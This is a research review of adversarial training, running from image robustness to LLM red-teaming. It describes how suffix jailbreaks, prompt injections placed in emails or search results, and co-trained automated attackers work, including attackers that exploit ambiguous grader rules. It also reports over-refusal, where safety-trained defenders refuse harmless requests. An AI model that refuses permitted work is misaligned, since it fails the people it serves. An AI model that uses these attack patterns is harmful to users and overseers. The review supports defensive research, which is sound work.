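This "robust overfitting" changes how to read the earlier comparisons. Saving the network at its best point cut its error by 8.2 percentage points, twice what friendly training gained over Mądry and colleagues' published figure. It also brought ordinary PGD training level with TRADES, which had a reported error of 43.4%. Rice and colleagues chose the best point using the test pictures, which slightly exaggerates the benefit, but a comparison between two kinds of attack can still mislead if one network stopped training nearer its best point than the other.

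Robust overfitting shows that further training on successful attacks can make a model easier to attack. It also occurred with one-step training and TRADES, so it isn't evidence against strong attacks in particular.

### Pictures that adversarial training cannot use

*Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied hard inputs instead of strong attacks. The researchers ranked the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training pictures by how often a network had misclassified them during training, then trained new networks on only the 10,000 easiest or the 10,000 hardest.

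| Training pictures | Ordinary training, no attack | Adversarial training, no attack | Adversarial training, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest 10,000 | 78.46% | 61.63% | 39.56% |
| Hardest 10,000 | 77.60% | 19.92% | 8.68% |

The hard pictures were nearly as useful as the easy ones for ordinary training, but adversarial training on them left the network less accurate under attack than random guessing among the ten classes. Removing the hard pictures from the full set raised accuracy under attack from 51.80% to 53.36%, while removing the easiest 10,000 lowered it to 49.71%. Removing the hard pictures also lowered accuracy on unattacked pictures by 2.5 points, so the network was still learning something from them.

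Lee and colleagues suggest that memorisation is the cause. An attacker can easily disturb the features that identify a hard picture, so the network can resist attacks on it only by memorising it, which doesn't help with new pictures. In their tests, a network trained with the 5,000 hardest pictures could resist attacks on all of them, while one trained without them could resist attacks on almost none. Part of that difference arises because the researchers had picked pictures that networks tend to get wrong. They also proved that adding hard examples lowers robustness in a simple mathematical model, but the proof assumes that hard examples contain no features that survive an attack.

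Removing hard pictures helped only up to a point. Robustness began to fall after the hardest fifth had gone, and the best cut-off depended on how large a change the attacker could make. The researchers therefore kept every picture but asked for less confidence on the hard ones. The target probability for the correct label became

1 − (1 − λ)s

where s is the picture's difficulty, scaled from 0 to 1, and λ is the target for the hardest picture. This raised accuracy under a strong combined attack from 51.80% to 54.03%, with almost no loss on ordinary pictures. Softening every label equally, by the same amount on average, gave 51.99%.

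### The case for concentrating on vulnerable examples

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *InfoAT*, started from the opposite belief, that the examples an attacker can break most easily matter most for the final robustness of a network. Their method gives these examples extra weight. It identifies them by the entropy of the network's prediction on the unaltered picture. The training loss is

CE(p(x′), y) + λ H(p(x)) ‖p(x′) − p(x)‖² − β H(p(x′))

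where p is the network's set of predicted probabilities, H is entropy, and CE is the usual loss for getting the label wrong. The middle term penalises the network when an attack changes its prediction, and the penalty is larger for pictures it was already unsure about. The last term discourages overconfidence under attack.

With a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10, InfoAT scored 57.95% under 20-step PGD, compared with 53.92% for TRADES and 51.47% for ordinary adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, a tougher test that combines several attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients, InfoAT scored 49.67%, TRADES 49.59% and ordinary adversarial training 47.25%. InfoAT's lead over TRADES shrank from about four points to less than a tenth of a point.

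Xu and colleagues also added their weights to an existing method, MART. This tests the weighting more directly. MART's score rose from 56.01% to 56.69% under PGD, but only from 48.45% to 48.50% under AutoAttack. InfoAT's remaining advantage over ordinary training may therefore come mainly from penalising changed predictions, which TRADES also does.

GAIRAT, a 2021 method, also gave more weight to the images that an attack could make the model misclassify in the fewest steps. Hitaj and colleagues (2021) later found that its gains shrank under better tests. Both cases weaken the argument for concentrating on the most vulnerable examples and show that a defence can look stronger than it is when tested against a familiar attack.

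The disagreement with Lee and colleagues is partly about what counts as hard. Their hardest pictures are ones the network repeatedly got wrong even without an attack. The network may normally get a picture that is easy to attack right, but by a narrow margin that extra training could widen. InfoAT also puts its extra weight on keeping the prediction stable, which doesn't require the network to memorise a label it can't otherwise learn.

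### Training language models on shorter attacks

In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked whether training a language model on short suffix jailbreaks could protect it against longer ones. In a suffix jailbreak, a program adds text to the end of a harmful request and searches for wording that makes the model comply. A longer suffix gives the program more text to adjust, but training on suffixes that long would take a lot of computation.

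Their answer is that training on suffixes with a length proportional to √M is enough to defend against suffixes with a length proportional to M. The theorem behind this gives an upper bound on the trained model's error under attack, and the bound grows with

√M_test / M_train

where M_test is the length of the suffix in the later attack and M_train is the length used in training. If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, the developer only has to double the training length to keep the ratio the same. The theorem describes how the lengths grow together, so it doesn't mean that ten tokens of training will defend against a hundred.

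The proof applies to a linear transformer, a simplified version of the network behind language models, on the task of working out a rule from examples in its input. That setting has no equivalent of refusing a harmful request. An upper bound also only limits how large the error can be, so the actual error could follow a different pattern. But Fu and colleagues also adversarially trained real language models and found that jailbreak success did rise with the ratio.

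This result helps developers with limited computing power, because training on short suffixes also protects against attacks with longer ones. It doesn't show that weaker attacks make better training data. The ratio falls as M_train rises, so for any given attack, the result favours longer suffixes in training. The result also covers only one kind of attack at different lengths, not an attacker who switches to role-play or a cipher.

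### From pictures to prompts

The min-max argument requires a fixed set of allowed changes that all leave the correct answer the same. Small changes to a picture meet this condition, and so does a suffix of limited length if it doesn't alter the request. Red-team prompts generally don't meet it, because an attacker can replace every word, change languages, spread a request over several messages or hide it in a document. Some rewrites also change what the model should do, as when a request for dangerous instructions becomes a harmless question about their history.

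Without such a set, there is no worst prompt to search for, and "the strongest attack" only means the strongest one a particular red team has found. Low loss on the attacks that team found therefore doesn't guarantee low loss on others. This removes the main theoretical reason for choosing the red team with the highest success rate, though its attacks may still be useful.

The lesson about testing isn't specific to images, so it carries over well. A model can learn to resist the attacks it trains on while remaining vulnerable to others, so the test attacks should be stronger than the training attacks and work differently. Developers can also easily guard against forgetting by keeping some older, weaker attacks in the training mix and checking after each round that the model still resists them.

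Robust overfitting may be less severe in language models, since safety fine-tuning usually makes far fewer passes through the data than the image experiments did. But testing the model on held-out attacks during training is a small burden compared with releasing a model that was trained past its best point. The final score should be measured on different attacks from those used to choose that point.

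Friendly training is harder to apply to agents. An automated red team often keeps rewriting an injection after its first success, until it works almost every time. A developer could save the version that first succeeded along with the final one. Under GRPO, the earlier version is more likely to produce the mixture of successes and failures that the model needs in order to learn. Experiments on agents would need to test whether training on it also preserves their ordinary skills, as friendly training did for image classifiers.

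Ambiguous requests and impossible tasks are the closest equivalents to hard inputs. Lee and colleagues' results suggest reducing the influence of these cases on training without deleting them all. A developer can find many of the impossible tasks by running each task without the injection before counting its failure as a successful attack.

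## Whether adversarial examples resemble later inputs

Even after a red team checks every success and removes the impossible tasks, its attacks may look little like the inputs the model receives after release. Representativeness is how closely the training attacks match the inputs on which the trained model will be judged. It depends on those inputs as well as the attacks, so the same set of attacks can represent hostile users well but ordinary users badly.

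Keeping only successful attacks changes the mix of inputs in a predictable way. Suppose a share p(t) of the inputs that people write are of type t, and the model fails on a fraction f(t) of those. Among the failures, the share of type t is

q(t) = p(t) f(t) / Σ p(s) f(s)

where the sum runs over all types s. Say 30% of questions ask for a date, 10% need a calculation, and the model gets 5% of the date questions, half of the calculations and 10% of everything else wrong. Calculations then make up 40% of the failures and dates only 12%. This shift can be useful, because it concentrates training where the model is weak. But f(t) describes one particular model, and some of that model's weaknesses are accidents.

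### Weaknesses that belong to one training run

Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020), in *Beat the AI*, measured how much of a model's failure depends on chance in training. For each of three models, they had people write questions about short passages and kept only those the model answered wrongly. They then retrained each model on its original data, changing only the random starting values and the order of the examples. The original models had answered none of the collected questions exactly right. On validation questions, the retrained copies got 19.7% right for BERT, 15.7% for RoBERTa and 10.7% for BiDAF, an older and weaker model.

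*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo et al., 2026) compared 150 small language models that had all received the same kind of safety training. When two models came from separate pretraining runs on the same data, the most effective of 91 jailbreak templates was the same for both in only 27% of pairs. The figure was 67% when the models shared a pretraining run and differed only in the random order of their safety training. A developer who repeats safety training on the same base model can therefore expect old attacks to stay relevant, but a new base model may be most vulnerable to a different attack.

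The practical loss may be small, though, because the ranking of attacks changes more between models than their overall usefulness does. Chang and colleagues also took the 10% of prompts that worked best against one model and tried them on a model from another pretraining run, where they worked about 93% as often.

### A randomised trial

Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021), in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, tested whether writing questions to fool a model produces better training data. They randomly assigned crowdworkers to try to fool one of two models, BERT or ELECTRA, or to write questions with no model involved. All three groups saw the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages and wrote five questions for each. Workers earned $0.75 per passage, and those with a model to fool earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled it. The 741 workers wrote over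 150,000 questions.

The researchers then built three training sets of about 11,300 questions each. For every passage on which at least one question had fooled BERT, the first set contained the questions that fooled it, the second contained the same number of random questions from the group trying to fool it, and the third contained the same number from the group that wrote questions without a model. They built three larger sets for ELECTRA in the same way, trained BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA on each of the six sets, and repeated every run ten times.

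The table covers the sets built around BERT. It gives the percentage of answers that matched exactly, averaged here over the three adversarial test sets from *Beat the AI* and over 12 question-answering datasets on subjects such as news, biomedicine and trivia.

| Model trained | Test | Questions that fooled BERT | Random questions from the same group | Questions written with no model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
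| BERT | Adversarial | 16.9 | 19.5 | 17.7 |
| BERT | Varied | 23.4 | 30.2 | 33.2 |
| RoBERTa | Adversarial | 32.8 | 33.5 | 24.3 |
| RoBERTa | Varied | 38.0 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| ELECTRA | Adversarial | 20.6 | 24.0 | 20.6 |
| ELECTRA | Varied | 29.5 | 34.5 | 35.9 |

Kaushik and colleagues conclude that training on adversarial questions usually helps models with other adversarial questions and hurts their performance on varied ones. The averages support the second claim more strongly than the first. Training on questions that fooled BERT gave only RoBERTa a large advantage on adversarial tests. On the varied tests, all three models did worse after training on these questions than after training on ordinary ones.

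The comparison between the first two columns of scores matters most for red-teaming, because those questions came from the same people with the same incentive and differed only in whether they had to succeed to be selected. Selecting for success made the data worse. Models trained on the random questions did better in all 36 comparisons on varied datasets, and every model had a higher average on adversarial tests when trained on them.

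The result held when each training set also included the 23,100 questions on which BERT had originally trained. Without them, the models could still learn from questions that BERT already answered well, which could have favored the random set. RoBERTa averaged 46.6% on the varied datasets after training on the original questions alone, 47.0% with the random adversarial questions added, and 42.2% with the fooling questions added. Errors by the writers may explain part of the gap, since a question with a wrong answer attached will usually "fool" a model, and other workers checked only about 20% of the questions.

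The questions also differed in content. Among 1,130 held-out questions from each set, 148 of the ordinary ones, written with no model, began with "when", compared with 103 of the random adversarial ones and 50 of those that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at dates, so writers who wanted the bonus avoided them. In samples of 100, numerical reasoning appeared in 7 ordinary questions, 18 random adversarial questions and 11 that fooled BERT. The ELECTRA samples showed no such increase, so this skew seems to be specific to BERT. The skew wasn't always harmful. On DROP, which tests numerical reasoning and was also collected adversarially, RoBERTa scored 34.1% after training on the questions that fooled BERT and 24.4% after training on ordinary ones.

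### Fooling a stronger model

Bartolo and colleagues varied the strength of the model that writers had to beat. They collected 10,000 training questions against each of BiDAF, BERT and RoBERTa, and compared them with 10,000 ordinary questions from SQuAD, a standard reading test. The table shows RoBERTa's F1 scores after training on each set. F1 here measures how much the words in the model's answer overlap with those in the correct one, on a scale of 0 to 100.

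| Model the writers had to fool | Ordinary SQuAD questions | Questions that beat BiDAF | Questions that beat BERT | Questions that beat RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8 | 53.8 | 34.0 | 22.1 |
| BiDAF | 80.0 | 64.3 | 51.5 | 39.9 |
| BERT | 75.1 | 60.7 | 49.8 | 38.8 |
| RoBERTa | 72.1 | 57.1 | 49.5 | 41.0 |

Training on any of the adversarial sets greatly improved performance on adversarial questions, but the questions written against the weakest model produced nearly all of the benefit. Questions that beat BiDAF raised RoBERTa's score on the hardest test from 22.1 to 39.9 and lowered its score on ordinary questions by 2.8 points. Questions that beat RoBERTa itself raised the hardest-test score by only 1.1 points more and lowered the ordinary score by 7.9 points more. They were also worse training data for the other two adversarial tests. Writers have to move further from ordinary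 questions to beat a stronger model, and they may also make more mistakes. Other people could confirm the answers to 88% of the questions written against BiDAF and 83% of those written against RoBERTa. The researchers removed the unconfirmed questions from the test sets but not from the training sets.

Adding ordinary data reversed the ranking. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on all 87,599 SQuAD training questions plus one adversarial set, its score on ordinary questions stayed between 86.5 and 86.7 whichever set they added. The adversarial questions that RoBERTa had answered incorrectly were now the best addition for all three adversarial tests. On the hardest test, RoBERTa scored 45.9 after training with those questions and 42.4 after training with the ones BiDAF had answered incorrectly.

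In the randomised trial, fooling questions did harm even with ordinary data mixed in, but the larger loss appeared on the 12 datasets left out of the mix. On questions of the same kind as the ordinary data, RoBERTa's score fell only from 73.5% to 72.6%. Bartolo and colleagues tested their mixed models on that kind of question, so the two results do not necessarily conflict. Including ordinary tasks in the training data therefore protects performance on those tasks, but a developer who tests only on similar ones could miss damage elsewhere. *Beat the AI* also used roughly nine ordinary questions for each adversarial one, while the trial used two.

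### Twenty rounds against a changing model

In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (2021), Wallace, Williams and colleagues suspected that earlier experiments had stopped after too few rounds. Retraining the model after each round, as in Active Attacks, forces attackers to find new ways to fool it, so the examples collected over enough rounds might cover most of the task.

Their task was to judge whether a passage implies a given sentence. They ran 20 rounds with a model they retrained after each round, 20 with a model that never changed, and 20 with no model, collecting 550 sentences per round. For the test, researchers wrote about 1,000 sentences without trying to fool any model.

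After four rounds, training on ordinary sentences had produced the most accurate model. By round 20, training on sentences written against the changing model produced the best accuracy, 84.4%, with 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary sentences. Training on sentences written against the fixed model gave an accuracy between the two. Unlike the trial, this experiment found a benefit on test questions that nobody had designed to be adversarial.

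Several differences could explain that. Wallace and colleagues kept sentences whether or not they had fooled the model, so their data resembles the trial's random adversarial questions more than the ones that fooled its model. At least three other people checked every label. The changing model also led writers to vary their sentences, which had more distinct word pairs and were less alike than those in the other two sets. These writers succeeded less often as the model improved, yet they produced the best training data. This doesn't mean failed attacks are better training data, since the later attempts faced a stronger model, but ranking the groups by success rate would have put the fixed model's data ahead.

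The most important difference is probably that the possible attacks on a chatbot or agent cover a far wider range than the ten passages in this experiment. All the training and test sentences concerned those passages, with about 700 training sentences for each. Many rounds of adversarial writing covered the passages thoroughly, but what the model learned didn't carry over to other text. On two tests with other passages, HANS and MNLI, all three kinds of data gave similar accuracy, and none improved on the model the researchers had started with.

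### Familiar and unfamiliar attacks in safety training

Safety experiments can show the same gap when they report gains on familiar and unfamiliar attacks separately. In *AutoRed*, Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) had a language model write harmful requests from the point of view of invented people, such as engineers and pharmacists. A second model predicted how many of six small chatbots each request would succeed against, and the researchers kept those predicted to succeed against at least five. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on refusals to 2,000 of these requests, mixed with 7,000 ordinary instructions. The table gives attack success rates.

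| Test prompts | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| AutoRed's hardest requests | 70.37% | 0.37% |
| ReNeLLM | 44.55% | 19.35% |
| BeaverTails | 1.57% | 0.14% |
| CodeChameleon | 2.56% | 3.66% |

The model became almost immune to requests made in the same way as its training data. Its failure rate on ReNeLLM's disguised requests fell by a little over half. CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as coding problems, became slightly more successful, but its success rate was already so low that this is weak evidence about transfer. The model's score on MT-Bench, a test of general ability out of 10, fell from 7.2 to 7.0.

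AutoRed's requests were also more varied, by average embedding distance, than those of each of five rival methods, yet ReNeLLM attacks still succeeded nearly a fifth of the time. AutoRed's requests cover different subjects, but most present a plausible professional asking a technical question. Diao and colleagues did not train a second model on another method's attacks, so we can't tell from the experiment whether AutoRed's data transferred better or worse than the alternatives.

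*ToolHazard* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to resist prompt injections that used three strategies, then tested it on three others. The attack success rate on the unseen strategies fell from 37.19% to 26.92%. When the training data included all six strategies, the rate fell to 25.45%, only about 1.5 points lower. This is good transfer, but about a quarter of the attacks still worked even when the model had trained on their strategies. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks may be small partly because the training wasn't very effective against either.

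Other results suggest that some defences hardly need representative attacks in their training data. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a method that selects and rescales a few of a model's attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words influence the next one. The method rejected an average of 96.44% of attacks when trained only on harmful requests without jailbreaks, and 96.58% when trained on three families of attack, two of them jailbreaks. *SecPO* (2026) reports that adversarial training on simple instruction-following examples also protected Qwen3.6-27B when it worked as an agent, and that none of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo and AgentDyn succeeded. These methods may work for the same reason that the single refusal restored safety in damaged models.

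Safety training on some attacks can also fail to protect against others. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) found that safety tuning on three kinds of unfinished harmful text made the model more vulnerable to most of the other kinds.

Filters that detect attacks have the same problem. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 datasets to train classifiers on Llama-3.1-8B's internal activity to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. When the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts, the classifiers ranked a random harmless prompt as more suspicious than a random malicious one 0.4% of the time. This rose to 8.8% when the test dataset was entirely new to the classifier. The classifiers had partly learned to recognise where a prompt came from, which doesn't help them detect attacks from other sources.

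### When security justifies a loss of average accuracy

A security team could reply that average accuracy is the wrong standard because attackers choose their inputs. An input that makes up one in a million ordinary messages can make up every message from someone who has learned that it works. Training data with a disproportionate share of strange and hostile inputs would then reflect the inputs that matter, and losing a few points of accuracy on ordinary tasks could be acceptable.

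The trade can be written as a simple comparison. Let a be the share of inputs that are attacks, s the reduction in attack success, and u the reduction in success on ordinary tasks. If a successful attack costs C and a failed ordinary task costs c, the training is worthwhile when

a × s × C > (1 − a) × u × c

Suppose one task in 10,000 contains an attack, and training cuts the success rate of attacks by 30 percentage points and the success rate on ordinary tasks by 5. The training does more good than harm if a successful attack is more than about 1,700 times as harmful as a failed task. An attack that empties a bank account could easily be that much worse than a failure that makes the user ask again, but an attack that produces a rude joke probably isn't.

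The reply assumes that s is a real reduction against attacks the developer hasn't seen. In the randomised trial, training on the questions that fooled BERT lowered BERT's and ELECTRA's accuracy on varied questions and gave them no average gain on other adversarial ones. A developer who measured s on AutoRed's own prompts would get 70 points, but the same training gave a reduction of 25 points against ReNeLLM. Attackers will also move to whatever still works, so even 25 points could overstate the benefit.

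This argument also assumes that the loss on ordinary inputs is unavoidable. In *Beat the AI*, mixing enough ordinary questions into the training data removed the loss on those questions and also improved the adversarial results. The full training method for agents from He and colleagues likewise preserved ordinary performance. Security can be a reason to accept a loss, but only one that remains after such measures.

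The value of u can be much larger than a few points. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave models two harmless general-knowledge questions in one prompt. After training with StruQ, a defence against prompt injection, Llama-3 refused 90% of the second questions, up from 4%, but only 6% of the first. Li and colleagues argue that the model learned to associate late positions in the prompt with attacks because the attacks in its training data tended to come there. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *DeShortcut-Align*, found that safety training can similarly teach reasoning models to refuse harmless requests containing sensitive words. Attackers can avoid these words and positions more easily than ordinary users who don't know that they trigger refusals, so the extra refusals may add little security.

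The argument is strongest for agents with access to money or private data, where one successful attack can do serious harm and someone is likely to look for one. It is much weaker for failures that need no attacker, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice to someone who asks a plain question, so training data for those failures needs to resemble what ordinary people write.

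## When stronger attackers do produce better defenders

The best evidence that a stronger attacker can produce a better defender comes from OpenAI's GPT-Red, an attacker that writes prompt injections for agents that read email, browse the web and write code. Wallace and colleagues trained it with about as much computing power as was used for the reinforcement learning of a recent production model. In scenarios from a 2025 competition, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 more often than human red-teamers did. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which resisted prompt injections better than the company's earlier models in every reported comparison.

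### Training the attacker and defenders together

Each round of GPT-Red's training gives the defender, an agent, an ordinary task and gives the attacker a goal, such as making the defender leak private data. The attacker may change one thing the defender will read, such as an email or a search result. It can try drafts on the defender and revise them before submitting a final version. Programs and other models check that the attack follows the rules, and an invalid attack receives no reward. The defender then encounters the attack partway through its task. The attacker is rewarded for reaching its goal, and the defender is rewarded for resisting the attack and finishing the user's task. Both learn from the outcome, so the attacker no longer gets rewarded for a trick once the defenders can resist it.

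*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* gives a theoretical reason to train this way. It treats training as a game with the objective

min over π_A max over π_D E[ r(x, y) ]

where π_A is the attacker's way of choosing a prompt x, π_D is the defender's way of choosing a reply y, and r is −1 for an unsafe reply and at least 0 for a safe one. Suppose the game reaches an equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. If some prompt still drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could send it every time and force the score down to −1, so the score at equilibrium would have to be −1 already. But the defender could then do better by refusing everything, which contradicts the equilibrium. At a true equilibrium, therefore, every prompt gets a safe reply.

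The proof relies on an attacker that can find any prompt that works, which is a reason to want a strong attacker. Real attackers find only some of those prompts, and nothing guarantees that training will reach an equilibrium. The theorem also depends on the judge, since "safe" means whatever the judge scores as safe.

### A trained attacker against two frozen ones

Wallace and colleagues compared three attackers by how well each trained a defender. The defender, a small GPT-5 model, had to follow a developer's rules while the attacker wrote messages meant to make it break them. The first attacker was a language model with frozen parameters, which wrote attacks on request. The second was also frozen but could test its drafts on the defender. The third kept learning along with the defender. On held-out tests, the defender's robustness rose fastest and finished highest when it trained against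 the third attacker.

This comparison measured training value, and the stronger attacker produced the better defender. In a related test, letting a frozen attacker revise its drafts against the defender raised its success rate more than giving it the same number of independent tries. Training improved the attacker further, and its later versions were better than its earlier ones at breaking nearly every version of the defender.

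The comparison doesn't separate the attacker's strength from its ability to adapt to the defender. The learning attacker started with simple attempts to override the rules and moved on to more complex attacks as those stopped working. This may have given the defender a steady supply of attacks it was ready to learn from. A strong, fully trained attacker with frozen parameters would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the experiment didn't include one.

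The choice of tests may also have favoured the learning attacker, because a defender trained against one was more likely to meet familiar strategies in them. OpenAI's tests of this kind of attack include six benchmarks. Four consist of attacks from trained attackers, a fifth mixes attacks from trained and frozen ones, and the sixth consists of attacks that people wrote for an online game.

### What GPT-5.6 resisted

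| Test of GPT-5.6 | What was new to the model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out attacks, datasets and domains | Stronger attacks from GPT-Red, new datasets and all coding-agent tasks | Resisted more than 50% in every test and up to 89% |
| New red-teaming exercise by GPT-Red | The scenarios | Fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded |
| Attacks that people wrote for the 2025 competition | The attackers and scenarios | Resisted all of them, after correction of one grading error |
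| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | The particular attacks | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

These results are strong, particularly the transfer to coding agents, which OpenAI had excluded from this training, but they are uneven. In the hardest held-out test, close to half of the attacks may still have worked, although labeling and grading errors prevent any model from scoring 100% on some tests.

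GPT-Red supplied attacks for training and also carried out the exercise in which fewer than 4% of attempts succeeded, so that exercise shows that GPT-5.6 can resist a familiar attacker in new scenarios. Independent human attackers wrote the competition attacks, but they did so before GPT-5.6 existed and could not adapt to it.

The jump from 5.2% to 95.9% is too large to be chance. GPT-5.1 had already received substantial robustness training, but not with attacks from a strong automated red team. OpenAI had been training its models on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors since GPT-5.2. Training on attacks from strong automated red teams very probably accounts for much of the gain, but comparing two product releases can't show how much, because the models also differ in their general abilities and the rest of their training.

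### The weaker half of the attacks

For at least one part of GPT-5.6's training data, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI took a set of GPT-Red's attacks and measured how often each one succeeded over several trials. They trained the model on the weaker half and kept the stronger half for testing.

GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half of the attacks but still learned to resist many of the stronger ones. No version trained on the stronger half, so nobody knows whether that would have worked better or worse. Because even the weaker attacks came from an exceptionally strong attacker, the result supports using a strong attacker to generate training data. It is not evidence for keeping only the attacks with the highest success rates.

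### One defender or several

In Wallace and colleagues' early experiments, an attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of strategies. Adding more defenders, especially ones robust to different kinds of attack, reduced this repetition. An attacker facing many defenders has a reason to probe each one for its weaknesses.

To check this, they trained an early version of GPT-Red against nine defenders with frozen parameters, then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. Many didn't transfer well, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to each defender. This shows more variety among the attacks, but they didn't train new models to compare the effects of attacks found against one defender with those found against nine.

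*TriPlay-RL* (2026) reports that its attacker had a higher success rate against each of the three test models after training against several defenders than after training against one. Adding defenders may therefore make attacks both stronger and more varied, which makes it harder to tell whether strength or variety improves the training data.

Updating a single defender helps less reliably. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) compares an attacker trained against a frozen defender with one trained against a defender that also learned. After 12 rounds, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same request was 49.6% of its starting value with the frozen defender and 89.1% with the learning one. Updating the defender delayed the loss of diversity but did not prevent it. Attacks that resembled earlier successes still had an advantage, even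 right after an update.

Each arm of that experiment had only one run, and the defender's updates were small. The defender learned from at most 64 successful attacks after every second round, while the attacker usually learned from several hundred examples in each round. Larger defender updates might force the attacker to change more, as in Active Attacks.

### Successes that exploit the rules or the grader

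Some of GPT-Red's successes depended on an ambiguous rule. In one example, the developer's instructions banned certain symbols, and the attacker asked for a reply in Chinese. The grading program treated the Chinese characters as banned symbols and recorded a failure. Wallace and colleagues report that their trained attackers commonly used such tricks.

Other attacks succeeded because of the model's limited abilities. One asked for a structure nested 50 levels deep, where the model was likely to mismatch the brackets and break a rule about valid formatting. That is a real error, but the model hadn't obeyed an attacker in the usual sense, so training it to resist instructions may not fix the problem.

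OpenAI filters out some invalid attacks during training. For jailbreaks, it rejects prompts that already contain the harmful material and only ask the model to translate or reformat it. But one of the six benchmarks consists of attacks that exploit ambiguity in the rules or the grading, so a higher score on it doesn't always mean better security.

### An attacker and defender in one model

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* describes Self-RedTeam, in which one language model takes turns as attacker and defender. The attacker rewrites plain requests, either to disguise a harmful one or to make a harmless one look suspicious. The defender has to refuse the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones.

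The researchers also trained an attacker against a defender that never changed. They had another model sort about 250 attacks from this attacker and about 250 from the co-trained one into 35 tactics. The attacker with the fixed opponent placed the request inside a detailed story in 86.3% of its attacks. Its effective number of tactics was 1.9, compared with 4.6 for the co-trained attacker. The fixed-opponent attacker's success rate stayed high throughout training, but its rewrites increasingly lost the harmful or harmless intent of the original request.

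The effect on the defender was smaller than one might expect from the difference in variety. The table gives attack success rates for the full method, which adds fine-tuning on ordinary conversations to both versions.

| Model | WildJailbreak, fixed prompts | WildJailbreak, co-training | HarmBench, fixed prompts | HarmBench, co-training | DAN, fixed prompts | DAN, co-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
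| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.5% | 53.9% | 19.3% | 17.8% | 32.8% | 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56.6% | 48.9% | 15.9% | 16.1% | 21.4% | 22.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.5% | 37.2% | 8.4% | 6.4% | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25.9% | 21.4% | 13.7% | 14.4% | 23.0% | 23.9% |

Co-training clearly helped on WildJailbreak, whose training set also supplied the requests that the attacker rewrote. It made little difference on the other two tests. Without the extra fine-tuning, co-training also helped on HarmBench for all four models and on DAN for the three Qwen models, but the models became worse at ordinary conversation with or without co-training.

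This experiment didn't vary attacker strength on its own. The defender in the comparison trained on requests that no attacker had rewritten, so it faced attacks that were weaker, less varied and never updated. Co-training also produced 50% more training examples. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gain.

### The stronger attacker can have the lower success rate

*CHASE* is harder to reconcile with a simple ranking by success rate. Training on its attacker's prompts protected a model better than training on prompts from PAIR (see the section on coverage), even though PAIR succeeded more often. When the CHASE attacker did succeed, it drew more detailed and convincing harmful replies, because its reward multiplied the quality of the reply by how well the reply served the original request.

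The published averages understate the gap in training value between PAIR's prompts and the CHASE attacker's, because those averages include PAIR's own attacks. Across the other four kinds of attack, training on PAIR's prompts cut the harmfulness score of the replies by about 9%, compared with 51% for the CHASE attacker's prompts. The two sets of attacks differed in variety as well as in success rate and quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of strength.

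The researchers then repeated the cycle, training the attacker against the improved defender and collecting new attacks each time. The average harm score on the five test attacks fell from 0.479 before training to 0.272, 0.162 and 0.115 after successive rounds. Over the three rounds, the attacker's success rate, which counts any reply that isn't a refusal, rose from 51% to 76%, while the harm score of the replies it drew fell from 0.47 to 0.22. The attacker therefore became stronger if a developer measures success rate, but weaker if they measure harm.

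The later rounds gave the defender more training as well as newer attacks. An equal amount of further training on the first round's attacks would have shown how much the new ones contributed. Some of the safety came from excessive caution. After the first round, the defender fully answered only 44.4% of 250 harmless requests in XSTest and refused many that involved games or fictional characters. Its score on a general conversation test fell from 7.42 to 5.50 out of 10.

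### Giving the attacker a head start

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) comes closer to varying the attacker's strength. Its full method starts the attacker from a model that has already learned single-turn attacks, then trains it against a defender that is also learning. When the researchers started the attacker from an ordinary model instead, the finished defender was about as helpful but less safe, with sharp increases in attack success on WildJailbreak and DAN. They ran each version three times.

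The head start may have given the attacker more strategies as well as more skill. All versions trained for the same 300 steps, so an attacker without the head start had to use some of those steps to learn the basics. A longer run might have narrowed the gap. Even so, the result is reasonable evidence that a defender with limited training time benefits from an opponent that can already attack well.

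An attacker may also need preparation before it can attack. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) found in *MAGIC* that an ordinary safety-trained model often refused to rewrite harmful requests, so they first fine-tuned it on examples covering 20 rewriting strategies. This would have made its attacks both stronger and more varied. They then trained the attacker and defender in turn as separate models, which avoids training one set of parameters towards opposite goals.

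### Choosing attacks by the improvement they produce

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that keeps generating new attacks and measures their value as training data. In each round, several red-teaming methods attack the current model. The system draws an equal number of successful attacks from each source and trains trial copies of the model on them. It favors the sources that improve safety most on held-out requests, then trains on more data from those sources. It keeps the new model only if safety has improved and the model still follows instructions and answers harmless requests nearly as well as before.

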